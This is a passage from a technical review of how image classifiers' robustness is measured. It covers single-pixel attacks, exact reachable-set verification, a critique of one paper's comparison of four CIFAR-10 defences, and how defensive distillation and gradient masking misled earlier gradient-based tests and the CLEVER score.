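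The DeepCheck results also show that gradients can be unreliable for choosing a pixel. Gopinath and colleagues ranked the pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. The top-ranked pixel was not attackable in any of the ten images, and the only attackable pixel in the image of a 3 ranked 254th. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value worked better: the top-ranked pixel was attackable in four images, and all ten had an attackable pixel among the top 21. Computing an exact reachable set at a badly chosen pixel may therefore find no error, even when a simple attack on another pixel could succeed.

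L0-TRE, the grid-search tool of Ruan, Wu and colleagues, can also be used as an attack. It ranks the pixels by how much changing each one can lower the network's confidence, then applies the change that lowers it most at each pixel in turn until the label changes. It then undoes any unnecessary changes. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images it changed 2.62 pixels on average, fewer than any of the five other tools in the comparison.

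The true average is at most 2.62, since a better search might find that fewer changes are enough. L0-TRE used a grid step of 0.5 in this test, so it tried at most three values in each dimension. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was only 78.30%, low even for 2018. Single-pixel robust accuracy depends on how many images needed only one change, which can't be worked out from the average.

### How far attacks fall short of exact answers

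Measuring an attack's error requires a network small enough for the smallest adversarial change to be computed exactly. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. For ten images and each of the nine wrong labels, they ran a strong gradient-based attack to search for the smallest change that produces that label. They then used Reluplex, an early exact verifier, to look for a smaller change by binary search, to a precision of 0.001.

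The exact L∞ distance was on average 11.6% smaller than the distance the attack found, both for an ordinary network and for an adversarially trained one. For the adversarially trained network, the exact distance averaged 0.193 and the attack's distance averaged 0.211. An image with these distances would appear safe in an attack with ε = 0.2, although an error exists within that range. These averages include only the cases that Reluplex finished, which were 38 of 90 for the ordinary network and 81 of 90 for the adversarially trained one.

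Some errors were much larger. In many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found, because the attack had settled in a local minimum. If the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for other labels of the same image. For an image of a 9 on the defended network, the exact distances were between 21% and 47% smaller. Trying more target labels would therefore not average out the error.

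The attack estimated the relative improvement from the defence more accurately than it estimated either network's robustness. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, the attack's average distance rose from 0.042 without the defence to 0.18 with it, a factor of 4.3. The exact average distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack overestimated both networks' robustness by about the same proportion, so the errors almost cancelled in the comparison. They may not cancel for other defences, especially those that cause gradient masking.

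Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) report a larger set of exact results in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. For each image, they search for the critical ε, the maximum safe radius when all pixels may change. They define the verification gap as the distance between the largest ε they can prove safe and the smallest at which they find an error. This gap corresponds to the distance between the two ends of the inequality above, but in units of input change instead of logits.

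Bosman and colleagues tested 12 ordinary MNIST networks on up to 200 images each, in steps of 0.002 in ε. The verifier ran out of time or memory at a decisive point in 61 of 2,301 cases, or 2.6%. In the others, the gap was no larger than one step. In a timing test, the version of the search they used averaged 12,750 seconds of processor time per image, or about three and a half hours. On CIFAR-10 and a collection of traffic signs, exact verification required too much computation to give reliable distributions for convolutional networks. Changing a single pixel involves far fewer free inputs, but the calculation must be repeated for every pixel.

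In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues avoid depending on one choice of ε by fixing the share of images that may fail and reporting the largest ε that the rest withstand. Their "robustness margin" is a size of input change, not a difference between logits. They needed about 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust, or 100 if they assumed that the critical values follow a log-normal distribution.

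### Opposite rankings

Two scores can rank the same networks in opposite orders, even when both scores are computed exactly. The example network starts with a margin of 1, which falls by at most 0.8, so no valid pixel value causes an error. Suppose a second network has the margin 0.1 − 0.2x, and the pixel value x again starts at 0.1. Its margin starts at 0.08 and falls to a minimum of −0.1 at x = 1. The largest drop is only 0.18, but the network makes errors at every pixel value above 0.5.

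| | Example network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 1 | 0.08 |
| Largest margin drop | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Drop divided by original margin | 0.8 | 2.25 |
| Can the pixel cause an error? | No | Yes |

The second network is more than four times as robust as the example network when measured by the largest margin drop, but only the example network is robust when measured by robust accuracy. Dividing the largest drop by the original margin makes the two measures agree. Their disagreement can matter in practice because adversarially trained networks tend to have smaller gaps between their two highest logits. A defence may reduce both the drops and the margins, and the drops alone do not show which shrank more.

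Attacks can also disagree with one another. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks in two ways. One attack gave a single pixel any colour, and the other changed every value by at most one of the 255 steps. Both used an evolutionary search called CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a distribution and adjusts it towards the better ones. These are the results for a ResNet, a common type of deep convolutional network, with and without three defences:

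| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Success rate, one pixel | Success rate, all pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.67% | 12% | 33% |
| Adversarial training | 87.11% | 22% | 3% |
| Total variance minimisation | 47.55% | 16% | 4% |
| Feature squeezing | 92.37% | 17% | 26% |

The four networks rank in almost the opposite order under the two attacks. Adversarial training gives the best result when every pixel may change slightly and the worst when one pixel may change a lot. Kotyan and Vargas attribute this to its training images, which contained small L∞ changes. They conclude that a fair test of a defence needs both kinds of attack.

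Success rates also don't reflect differences in accuracy. Total variance minimisation, which smooths images before classification, has the second-lowest success rate for both attacks, but with it the network correctly classifies fewer than half of the unattacked images. If the attacked images were all correctly classified at first, robust accuracy is a(1 − s), where a is the accuracy and s is the success rate. For one-pixel changes, this gives about 40%, against 82% for the undefended network.

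The evidence that adversarial training increases vulnerability to one-pixel changes is weaker than it appears from the table. Each rate comes from 100 images, and when Kotyan and Vargas attacked a different set, the rate for the undefended ResNet was 29% instead of 12%. The rate also depends on the search method, since differential evolution succeeded on 24% of images for the undefended ResNet and CMA-ES on 12%. A better search can only find more errors, so 24% is the more informative figure for those images, and it is slightly higher than the 22% for adversarial training. In the attack on all pixels, the difference between 33% and 3% is too large to be due to sampling error.

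Kotyan and Vargas also compared the ResNet with CapsNet, a network of a very different design. Which network appeared more robust depended on the search method, both in the one-pixel attack and in the attack on all pixels. With one pixel, differential evolution succeeded on 24% of images for the ResNet and 21% for CapsNet, while CMA-ES succeeded on 12% and 20%. With all pixels, the rates were 5% and 11% for differential evolution but 33% and 13% for CMA-ES.

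### The case for each approach

Attacks have the advantage of working on almost any classifier. The one-pixel attack needs only the output probabilities, so it can test networks whose weights are secret or that have no usable gradients. It also scales to large images. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with inputs of 227 × 227 pixels, Su and colleagues needed 25,600 evaluations per image on average. By contrast, Bosman and colleagues write that exact verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of weights.

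A score based on attacks may also reflect a real threat more closely. An attacker who sees only the probabilities and has a limited number of queries may never find an error that occupies a tiny part of the input set. The success rate of an attack with the same limits estimates the risk from such an attacker, whereas the largest margin drop does not depend on how rare an error is. Each successful attack also gives developers an image to inspect or add to the training data.

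Scores based on attacks depend on the skill of whoever designs the attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that later attacks broke more than half of the defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a proof covers every input in the set, while a test checks only one. An exact calculation gives the same result whoever runs it, apart from rounding and software errors. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) therefore recommends complete verification, which settles every case given enough time, as a faithful way to compare two networks.

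Over-approximations do not have this advantage. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that a network trained for one verification method can score poorly under another. A low proven robust accuracy may therefore mean that the verifier's bounds are loose, just as a high robust accuracy under attack may mean that the attack is weak. Only an exact result, or lower and upper bounds that are equal, rules out both possibilities.

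Running an attack on every image first limits set computation to the images where the attack finds no error. If it finds errors in 30 of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the exact method has to examine at most 70 × 1,024 = 71,680 pixels instead of 102,400. This still gives the exact robust accuracy, but not the largest margin drop for the 30 images with errors, because a pixel that the attack did not try may cause a larger drop than the one that caused the error.

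## The comparison of four CIFAR-10 networks

Yang and colleagues used single-pixel reachable sets to compare four CIFAR-10 networks. One had no defence, and the others had been through PGD training, defensive distillation or TRADES. The comparison has four steps:

1. Take the test images correctly classified as "Plane", the CIFAR-10 class for aeroplanes.
2. Let the most sensitive pixel of each image vary with ε = 1.
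3. Compute the outputs the network can then produce, and normalise the logits to lie between 0 and 1.
4. Plot the original and the changed output in the plane of the two highest logits, and measure the segment between them.

The length of the segment is thus a version of the largest output change that takes only two of the ten classes into account. These are the results:

| Network | Mean length | Standard deviation | Mean as a share of the undefended network's |
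|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.040 | 0.031 | 100% |
| Distillation | 0.034 | 0.025 | 85% |
| PGD | 0.012 | 0.008 | 30% |
| TRADES | 0.010 | 0.006 | 25% |

Yang and colleagues infer that the networks with shorter segments are more robust. If so, TRADES and PGD training improve robustness a great deal, while distillation improves it little. RobustBench ranks TRADES, PGD training and no defence in the same order, but its attacks change every pixel slightly, so the agreement doesn't confirm a result about single pixels.

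### From short segments to robustness

The lengths show that a defence makes networks more robust to single-pixel changes only if five premises hold:

- The segment is the longest that any valid colour of any one pixel can produce.
- A given length means the same in all four networks.
- Networks with shorter segments misclassify fewer of the altered images.
- Aeroplanes are representative of the other nine classes.
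- The defence causes the difference, and not some other feature of the networks or of the images chosen for them.

### Is it the longest segment?

Yang and colleagues do not clearly state whether they used their exact method or their fast one here, but the running times suggest the fast one. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of aeroplanes, so if each network classifies about 800 of them correctly, the experiment involves 3,200 pixels across the four networks. The exact method takes an estimated week or more per pixel, so it would need more than 60 years without parallel processing. The fast method takes about 2 seconds per pixel and would need less than two hours.

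The fast method can miss outputs, so the lengths it computes may be too short, and by different amounts in different networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur found fewer linear pieces in PGD-trained networks than in ordinary ones, which suggests that the fast method discards less of their reachable sets. If so, the true gap between the undefended and PGD networks would be wider than reported. The distilled network is harder to judge because the fast method uses gradients to choose which neurons to follow, and distillation shrinks gradients.

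The choice of pixel can introduce a similar error. Even the fast method would take about 76 days to run on all 1,024 pixels of 3,200 images without parallel processing. Ranking the pixels by gradient is much quicker, but in the DeepCheck experiments the top-ranked pixel was never one that could cause an error. If a quick ranking works worse on one network than on another, the first network will have shorter segments even if it is no more robust.

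Yang and colleagues do not mention clipping, so the longest segment may belong to a colour that no image can contain, which would make the measured length too long. Since a search that misses outputs makes the lengths too short, the reported means may be neither lower nor upper bounds on the effect a valid change can have.

### Does a length mean the same in every network?

The answer depends on how the outputs were normalised, which Yang and colleagues do not specify. They may have applied softmax, rescaled each output separately to run from 0 to 1, or rescaled all outputs using the lowest and highest logits the network produces on any image, which would give every output the same divisor.

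Suppose a network gives an image the logits 6 for plane, 4 for ship and −4 for bird, and changing one pixel turns them into 5, 4.5 and −4. Over all images, the network's logits range from −10 to 30. The same change then gives three very different lengths:

| Normalisation | Original output (plane, ship) | Changed output (plane, ship) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.37 |
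| Each output separately | 1, 0.80 | 1, 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Whole network | 0.400, 0.350 | 0.375, 0.363 | 0.03 |

A mean of 0.040 could therefore describe a network whose outputs barely move or one whose classes come close to changing places.

Each procedure could also distort the comparison between networks. The effect of softmax depends on the scale of each network's logits. Rescaling each output separately keeps the correct class at 1 as long as it has the highest logit, so the segment shows only how the runner-up moves relative to the highest and lowest logits. If all outputs share a divisor, one unusual image can determine it. If one image in the example had a logit of 70, the divisor would rise from 40 to 80 and all the other lengths would halve.

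Plotting only two classes loses further information. Suppose the plot shows plane and ship, and the logits of plane, ship and bird change from 5, 3 and 2 to 5, 3 and 6. The label changes to bird, but neither plotted logit changes. With softmax, the plotted values would change, because the higher logit for bird lowers the other two probabilities. Dividing the logits by a common divisor would give a length of zero.

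### Do shorter segments mean fewer errors?

Let a be the normalised value of the correct class in the original output and b that of the runner-up. The runner-up overtakes the correct class only if the output crosses the diagonal of the plane, where the two values are equal. The shortest path to the diagonal has length

(a − b)/√2

so a segment of length d can reach it only if the gap a − b is at most √2 · d. For the mean lengths in the experiment, the largest such gap is 0.057 for the undefended network, 0.048 for distillation, 0.017 for PGD and 0.014 for TRADES.

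The missing information is whether images have gaps this small. If a typical gap were 0.10 in the undefended network and 0.015 in the PGD network, a typical segment could change the label only in the PGD network, even though that network's segments are 70% shorter. This is realistic because adversarially trained networks have smaller gaps between their top logits.

The attacks of Kotyan and Vargas suggest that something like this can happen. Their one-pixel attacks had success rates of 24% against the undefended ResNet and 22% against the adversarially trained one. These results come from other networks and small samples, so they don't refute the comparison of segments, but they show no sign of a threefold improvement in robustness to one-pixel changes.

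Counting the errors would avoid the problem of scale, since order-preserving normalisation never changes a label. Yang and colleagues use red in their plots to mark the images whose label changed, but they don't say in the text how many there are for any of the four networks. Dividing these counts by the number of images tested would give the share of images with a known error at the chosen pixel.

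### A conflict within the same paper

The short segments are hard to reconcile with the verification test in the same paper, where changing one sensitive pixel by at most 0.15 caused errors in 87 of 100 CIFAR-10 images. If the images and network were the same, at least 87 would also be unsafe at ε = 1.

Suppose 87% of the aeroplane images in the comparison were unsafe for the undefended network, with the runner-up overtaking the correct class each time. The mean length over all images is 0.040, so the mean over the unsafe ones could be at most 0.040/0.87, or 0.046. In those images, the original gaps between the two classes would then average at most 0.065. As softmax probabilities, that would be something like 0.53 for plane and 0.47 for the runner-up. The network would therefore give the two classes nearly equal probabilities for most of the aeroplanes it classifies correctly, whereas ordinary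 networks are usually far more confident.

Several differences between the two tests could explain the conflict:

- The undefended network in the comparison may be a different and more robust one.
- Aeroplanes may be less vulnerable than the images in the verification test.
- The fast method may have missed the outputs with errors, which the exact method in the verification test would have found.
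- The normalisation may have used a large divisor, so that even a short segment can cross the diagonal.

The units of ε might differ as well. Many programs subtract the mean from each colour channel and divide by its standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the full range. If Yang and colleagues did this in the comparison, ε = 1 would allow changes of about 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. That is still more than the 0.15 in the verification test, unless the verification test used the usual scale and the comparison used a much finer one.

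The number of red images would narrow the list of possible causes. If most of the images were red, the normalisation would be the likely cause, and the lengths would be weak evidence about errors. If few were, the cause would more likely be the network, the class or the method of computation.

### One class, and unknown accuracies

Results for aeroplanes may not hold for other classes. Su and colleagues counted how often their one-pixel attack turned images of each class into each other class. For most pairs, the attack succeeded about equally often in both directions, but it turned ships into aeroplanes very often and aeroplanes into ships much less often. A test that starts only from aeroplanes would miss the direction in which this attack succeeds more often. A defence may also change which classes a network confuses, so the four networks could rank differently for ships.

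The networks' accuracy matters because the test includes only correctly classified images. If Yang and colleagues selected the images separately for each network, a less accurate network would have been tested on fewer and probably easier images. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so separate selection would favour PGD and TRADES. Yang and colleagues don't report the four networks' accuracies, but the standard deviations limit how much of the difference selection can explain.

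Suppose the undefended network classifies 900 aeroplanes correctly and a defended one misses 150 of these. Removing a share q of the images lowers the mean by at most

s · √(q/(1 − q))

where s is the standard deviation over all of them. With s = 0.031 and q = 1/6, the greatest possible reduction is 0.014. The undefended network's mean on the remaining 750 images would therefore be at least 0.026, more than twice the mean for PGD or TRADES. Easier images alone cannot account for the short segments of these two networks unless their accuracy on aeroplanes was very low.

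The advantage of distillation is much more fragile. By the same formula, removing about 4% of the images could lower the undefended network's mean from 0.040 to 0.034. Those images would need segments several times as long as those of the other images, but the difference could be smaller if more images were removed.

### What the spread allows

The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images. With 800 images per network, it is 0.0011 for the undefended network and 0.0009 for the distilled one. The two means differ by 0.006, about four times the standard error of the difference (0.0014), which is too much to be due to chance in which aeroplane images are in the test set.

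The two distributions still overlap heavily. Lengths cannot be negative, and the standard deviations are more than half as large as the means, so a few long segments probably pull each mean upwards. A log-normal distribution, where the logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve, has this shape. The last column below uses it to estimate how often an image picked at random for the second network has a shorter segment than one picked at random for the first:

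| Networks compared | Difference in means | Difference in standard errors | Chance that the second has the shorter segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended and distillation | 0.006 | 4 | 56% |
| Undefended and PGD | 0.028 | 25 | 90% |
| PGD and TRADES | 0.002 | 6 | 57% |

A 50% chance would mean no tendency either way, so distillation is only slightly better than no defence on a typical image. The difference is still detectable with 800 images. The same is true of TRADES compared with PGD. Their means are reported to three decimal places, so the true difference could be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.003.

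These standard errors reflect only the choice of images. The mean length could also vary between training runs that start from different random weights, but the experiment used only one network per defence, so it could not measure this variation. If the variation were 10%, the gaps between the undefended and distilled networks and between PGD and TRADES would each be little more than one standard error, while the gap between the undefended and PGD networks would still be almost seven. The experiment therefore gives fairly strong evidence that the normalised outputs of the PGD and TRADES networks moved less on aeroplanes, but it does not establish which of these two methods is better or whether distillation helps.

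### An earlier ranking of seven networks

In the closest earlier comparison, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska made different compromises. Their seven MNIST networks had 5 to 19 layers, various combinations of layer types, and accuracies from 95% to 99%. They shrank the images so that the deeper networks would tend to overfit, fitting the training images at the expense of new ones. They tested two images of each digit and chose the groups of pixels by hand.

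| | Seven MNIST networks | Four CIFAR-10 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the networks | Number and type of layers | Defence |
| Images | 20, from all ten classes | All correctly classified images of one class |
| Pixels that vary | Eight at a time, in four groups | One |
| Measure | Range of a class probability | Length of a segment between normalised logits |
| Accuracies | 95% to 99% | Not reported |
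| Results on errors | Share of safe images | Marked in plots, not counted in the text |

The share of safe images is the most useful addition because it shows that the diameters in this experiment had some connection with errors, which the mean segment lengths on CIFAR-10 do not show. Network 6 was the safest and one of the two with the smallest reachability diameters, while networks 1, 2 and 3 did badly on both scores. No network was safe on every image and group of pixels. The agreement between the scores is partly arithmetic, because an image whose correct class starts with a probability near 1 cannot change label if that probability varies by less than 0.5.

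The choice of pixels also mattered. Over all seven networks, two of the pixel groups had larger diameters and produced more errors than the other two. The networks' safety was fairly consistent within each group, so Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska conclude that some groups are easier to attack whatever the network. Comparing networks on a single fixed group could therefore misrepresent their robustness. Choosing the most sensitive pixel of each image, as Yang and colleagues did, is closer to the worst case, provided the search finds that pixel.

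The MNIST ranking is also less certain than it looks in the boxplots. The 80 diameters for each network come from only 20 images, so they are not independent. The calculation allowed an error of 0.05 at each end of a range, so a diameter could be wrong by up to 0.1, and the narrowest range for one image of a 9 was only 0.058 wide. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska suggest that networks with well-chosen layers are safer than very shallow or very deep ones, but the number and types of layers changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

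Under their definition of robustness, networks can be compared only for a particular input set and function of the output. Each CIFAR-10 segment therefore supports a statement about one pixel in one aeroplane image, and any general claim about a defence has to rest on the choice of images, pixels and networks.

### Later versions, code and related experiments

The paper by Yang and colleagues has a single version, dated 22 June 2021, so no revision has added the missing formula or counts. It refers to its supplement only for details of the rival verifiers. *Reachability Analysis and Repair of Deep Neural Networks in Autonomous Systems* (Yang, 2022), the first author's dissertation, returns to the subject. Its abstract states that reachability methods allow the robustness of image classifiers to be "fairly evaluated", and describes the fast method as an under-approximation. If the comparison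 used that method, it would be fair only if the method missed about the same proportion of the largest change in every network.

*Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, by Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, presents a software tool that came out of this work. The tool's public code, *Veritex*, includes an example that varies pixels of a CIFAR-10 image and plots the resulting reachable set together with sampled outputs. Its instructions label this example as fast analysis. They also list scripts for reproducing a later paper's results on verifying and repairing unsafe networks, but none for the comparison of four defences. To repair a network, the tool uses the reachable set to find outputs that violate a safety condition, then retrains the network until none remain.

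In *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2025) observe that existing methods for computing reachable sets often make it hard to achieve both accuracy and scalability. They combine a more flexible kind of zonotope with a technique for reducing the size of the network. Better methods could remove the doubt about missed outputs, but the choice of normalisation and the missing margins would affect a comparison of defences even if every set were exact.

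In *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, Marro used a stronger design for comparing training methods. Marro trained three small networks for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, each in three ways, and applied a provably optimal attack to them. Using three architectures per dataset makes it possible to check whether a training method has the same effect in each. The experiment does not replicate the single-pixel comparison, but the same design would suit a replication, with several networks per defence and a count of the errors at each pixel.

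## Whether computing output sets avoids the errors of gradient-based tests

In 2015, gradient-based attacks almost always failed against networks trained with defensive distillation. Within a year, new attacks succeeded on every image tested. Yang and colleagues propose reachable sets as a fairer way to compare defences, but computing these sets avoids this kind of error only if no step of the test depends on gradients.

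### How distillation defeats an attack

Distillation adds a temperature T to softmax, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature moves the probabilities closer together. The method has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record the class probabilities. These "soft labels" might give an image of a 7 a probability of 80% for 7 and 20% for 1.
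3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

During training, softmax divides the logits by 100, so the distilled network learns logits about 100 times as large as usual. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

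At T = 1, these logits are no longer scaled down. Suppose they are 200 for cat, 100 for dog and −100 for frog. At T = 100 the probability of cat is 0.71, but at T = 1 it differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the cat logit is the probability of cat minus 1, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. An attack that follows the gradient of this loss therefore leaves the input unchanged.

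Papernot and colleagues saw small gradients as a sign of a smoother network, whose output would vary little around each image. They reported that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰ and that it cut attack success on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. The average number of input values an attacker had to change rose by 790% on MNIST and 556% on CIFAR-10.

### The attacks that broke it

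Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made the first successful attack by slightly modifying the one Papernot and colleagues had used, which sets a few pixels to black or white. They divided the logits by T before softmax, so that the gradients no longer vanished, and made two smaller changes. On a distilled network, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images by changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded for 86% of images and needed 45 pixels. The comparison is not quite fair, because they had adjusted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

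Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks for the L0, L2 and L∞ distances. All three succeeded on 100% of images, with and without distillation. These are the average distances at which they produced a randomly chosen wrong label:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
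| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80%. Still, an L∞ distance of 0.023 is less than 6 of the 255 steps in pixel intensity, and the number of changed pixels rose by only 15%.

The temperature experiments are stronger evidence that distillation had mainly disabled the old attack. On MNIST, that attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With the new L2 attack, the distance to an error barely correlated with temperature (−0.05).

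Vanishing gradients do not explain every failure. One version of the old attack used the logits directly, so its gradients did not vanish, but it treated all logits as equally important. It might skip a useful change that also raised another logit from −100 to −90, although that increase has practically no effect on the probabilities. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

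They also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They altered images until an ordinary network scored a wrong class well above the correct one, then gave those images to the distilled network. Such images often fool a second network too, and distillation did not prevent this.

### Gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines gradient masking as the lack of "useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. The gradients may be zero, as with distillation, or point in an unhelpful direction, but the adversarial examples still exist.

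In the example network, the gradient is 0 at x = 0.1, so a gradient-based attack that starts there does not move and misses the drop of 0.8.

Random restarts solve the problem in this case. A starting value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has a 20% chance of landing on the flat part below 0.2, and from anywhere else the gradient leads towards the minimum at x = 0.6. Five independent starts would all fail only about 0.03% of the time. Restarts would also fail against a defence that flattens nearly the whole range.

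Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They describe three causes, each with its own remedy:

- Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixel values. The attack runs this step normally but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.
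- Others transform the image at random, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Others run a long chain of computations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attack searches over a different set of variables, for which the gradient stays usable.

PGD training was one of the two defences that did not rely on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues report that it has a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ bound of 0.031. They also note that training only on L∞ changes gives limited protection against changes measured by other distances, such as single-pixel changes.

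They also list warning signs of gradient masking: random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses, an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with it, or a larger allowed change doesn't raise the success rate. These signs also apply to single-pixel tests. A further sign, that an attack with no limit on the change fails on some images, doesn't apply when only one pixel may change, because a network can give the same label for every valid colour of that pixel, as the example network does.

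Masking can also be partial. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes to measure the degree of masking directly, without designing a new attack for each defence. A comparison of several networks can be distorted if some mask their gradients more than others.

The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. MeanSparse lost first place on RobustBench because of such an attack. But even adaptive attacks can't prove a defence safe, however many of them fail, as Athalye and colleagues point out.

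### CLEVER, a score without attacks

A test can depend on gradients even if it doesn't use attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, which estimates the distance within which an image has no adversarial example. It starts from a Lipschitz bound. Let g be the network's score for the predicted class minus its score for another class j. If g never changes faster than L per unit of distance, no change to the image smaller than g/L can make class j win.

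Computing L exactly for a large network is too expensive, so CLEVER estimates it from samples:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within a fixed distance R of the image, compute the gradient of g at each, and keep the size of the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper limit, which serves as the estimate of L.
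4. Divide g at the original image by the estimate. If the result exceeds R, use R instead.

The distribution comes from extreme value theory, under which the maxima of large samples can follow only three families of distributions. Weng and colleagues chose the family with a finite upper limit because the gradients of the networks they consider are bounded. The sampled maxima fitted it well in nearly all their tests.

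On the example network with zB = 0.3, CLEVER works as intended despite the flat start. The margin starts at 0.7 and the steepest slope is 2. If the samples cover the whole range of the pixel, almost every batch includes that slope, so the score is 0.35, which is below the distance of 0.45 to the nearest error.

Distilled networks received higher CLEVER scores, which indicate greater robustness. With distillation, the average L2 score rose from 0.072 to 0.130 on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network and from 0.721 to 0.865 on MNIST. Weng and colleagues took this as evidence that distillation makes networks more resilient, although their attacks succeeded on every image.

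The rating could still be right, because an attack with no limit on the size of the change can succeed on every image even when a network is fairly robust. Carlini and Wagner's attack also needed larger changes on the distilled CIFAR-10 network, with an average L2 distance of 0.285, compared with 0.195 on the ordinary network. If CLEVER gives a true lower bound, the average distance to the nearest error is between 0.072 and 0.195 for the ordinary network and between 0.130 and 0.285 for the distilled one. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which network is more robust.

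The score is sometimes clearly not a lower bound. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the L2 score for up to 25% of images exceeded the distance to an error that the attack had already found.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, describes the general problem as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network to round each pixel value up to one of a fixed number of levels. With 255 levels, the images look the same and the errors remain, but the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would therefore give the network the highest possible score, as if its output were constant.

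CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump in the staircase with a steep ramp. If the ramps fill one ten-millionth of a single pixel's range, there is about a 95% chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples miss them. The true slope on the ramps is enormous, so a correct Lipschitz bound would be close to zero, but CLEVER would usually report R.

Goodfellow also argues that rounding inside a computer can have the same effect by accident. If a unit's output is so close to its limit that its gradient rounds to zero, CLEVER gives a high score without warning.

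Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER uses logits, so the saturation of softmax doesn't affect it. They add that it samples many points around the image, so it is likely to escape a small flat area. They also say that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know their own network and can apply BPDA to a staircase by treating its slope as 1.

They tested the third point on a 121-layer ImageNet network, with two input steps that mask gradients: reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression. For randomly chosen wrong labels, the average score was 0.356 without either step, 0.262 with the bit reduction and 0.278 with JPEG compression. With BPDA, masking therefore did not inflate the score.

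Goodfellow accepts that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates if the user knows what is masking the gradients and can remove it. The reply does not help a user who is unaware of the masking, for example because it arose during training. It also introduces a second version of CLEVER based on second derivatives, but this version still relies on samples and can fail in the same way.

### Does an exact set avoid the problem?

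The argument for reachable sets is that the exact method never uses a gradient. Multiplying the logits by 100, as distillation roughly does, doesn't move the boundaries of the linear regions or change which colours cause an error.

The exact method also handles Goodfellow's ramps correctly. A layer of ReLUs can reproduce the ramps with two breakpoints each, and the method finds every breakpoint, however narrow the ramp is. If a ten-step staircase with ramps is added to the example network, CLEVER's samples may all fall outside the ramps, but the exact method still finds the largest drop, which is 0.8.

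However, masking can make the exact calculation slow. Placing 255 ramps in each channel of a colour pixel would cut the full cube into 511³ pieces, or about 133 million. At the speed Yang and colleagues reported, processing them would take roughly 40 hours, not counting the extra pieces created by the network's own ReLUs.

The method also does not cover some defences, such as random transformations, which have no single reachable set, and JPEG compression, which is not a continuous piecewise linear function. Zhang and Xu list both flexibility and scale among the difficulties of set-based methods. These gaps in coverage do not affect the comparison of the four CIFAR-10 networks, because PGD training, distillation and TRADES change only the weights.

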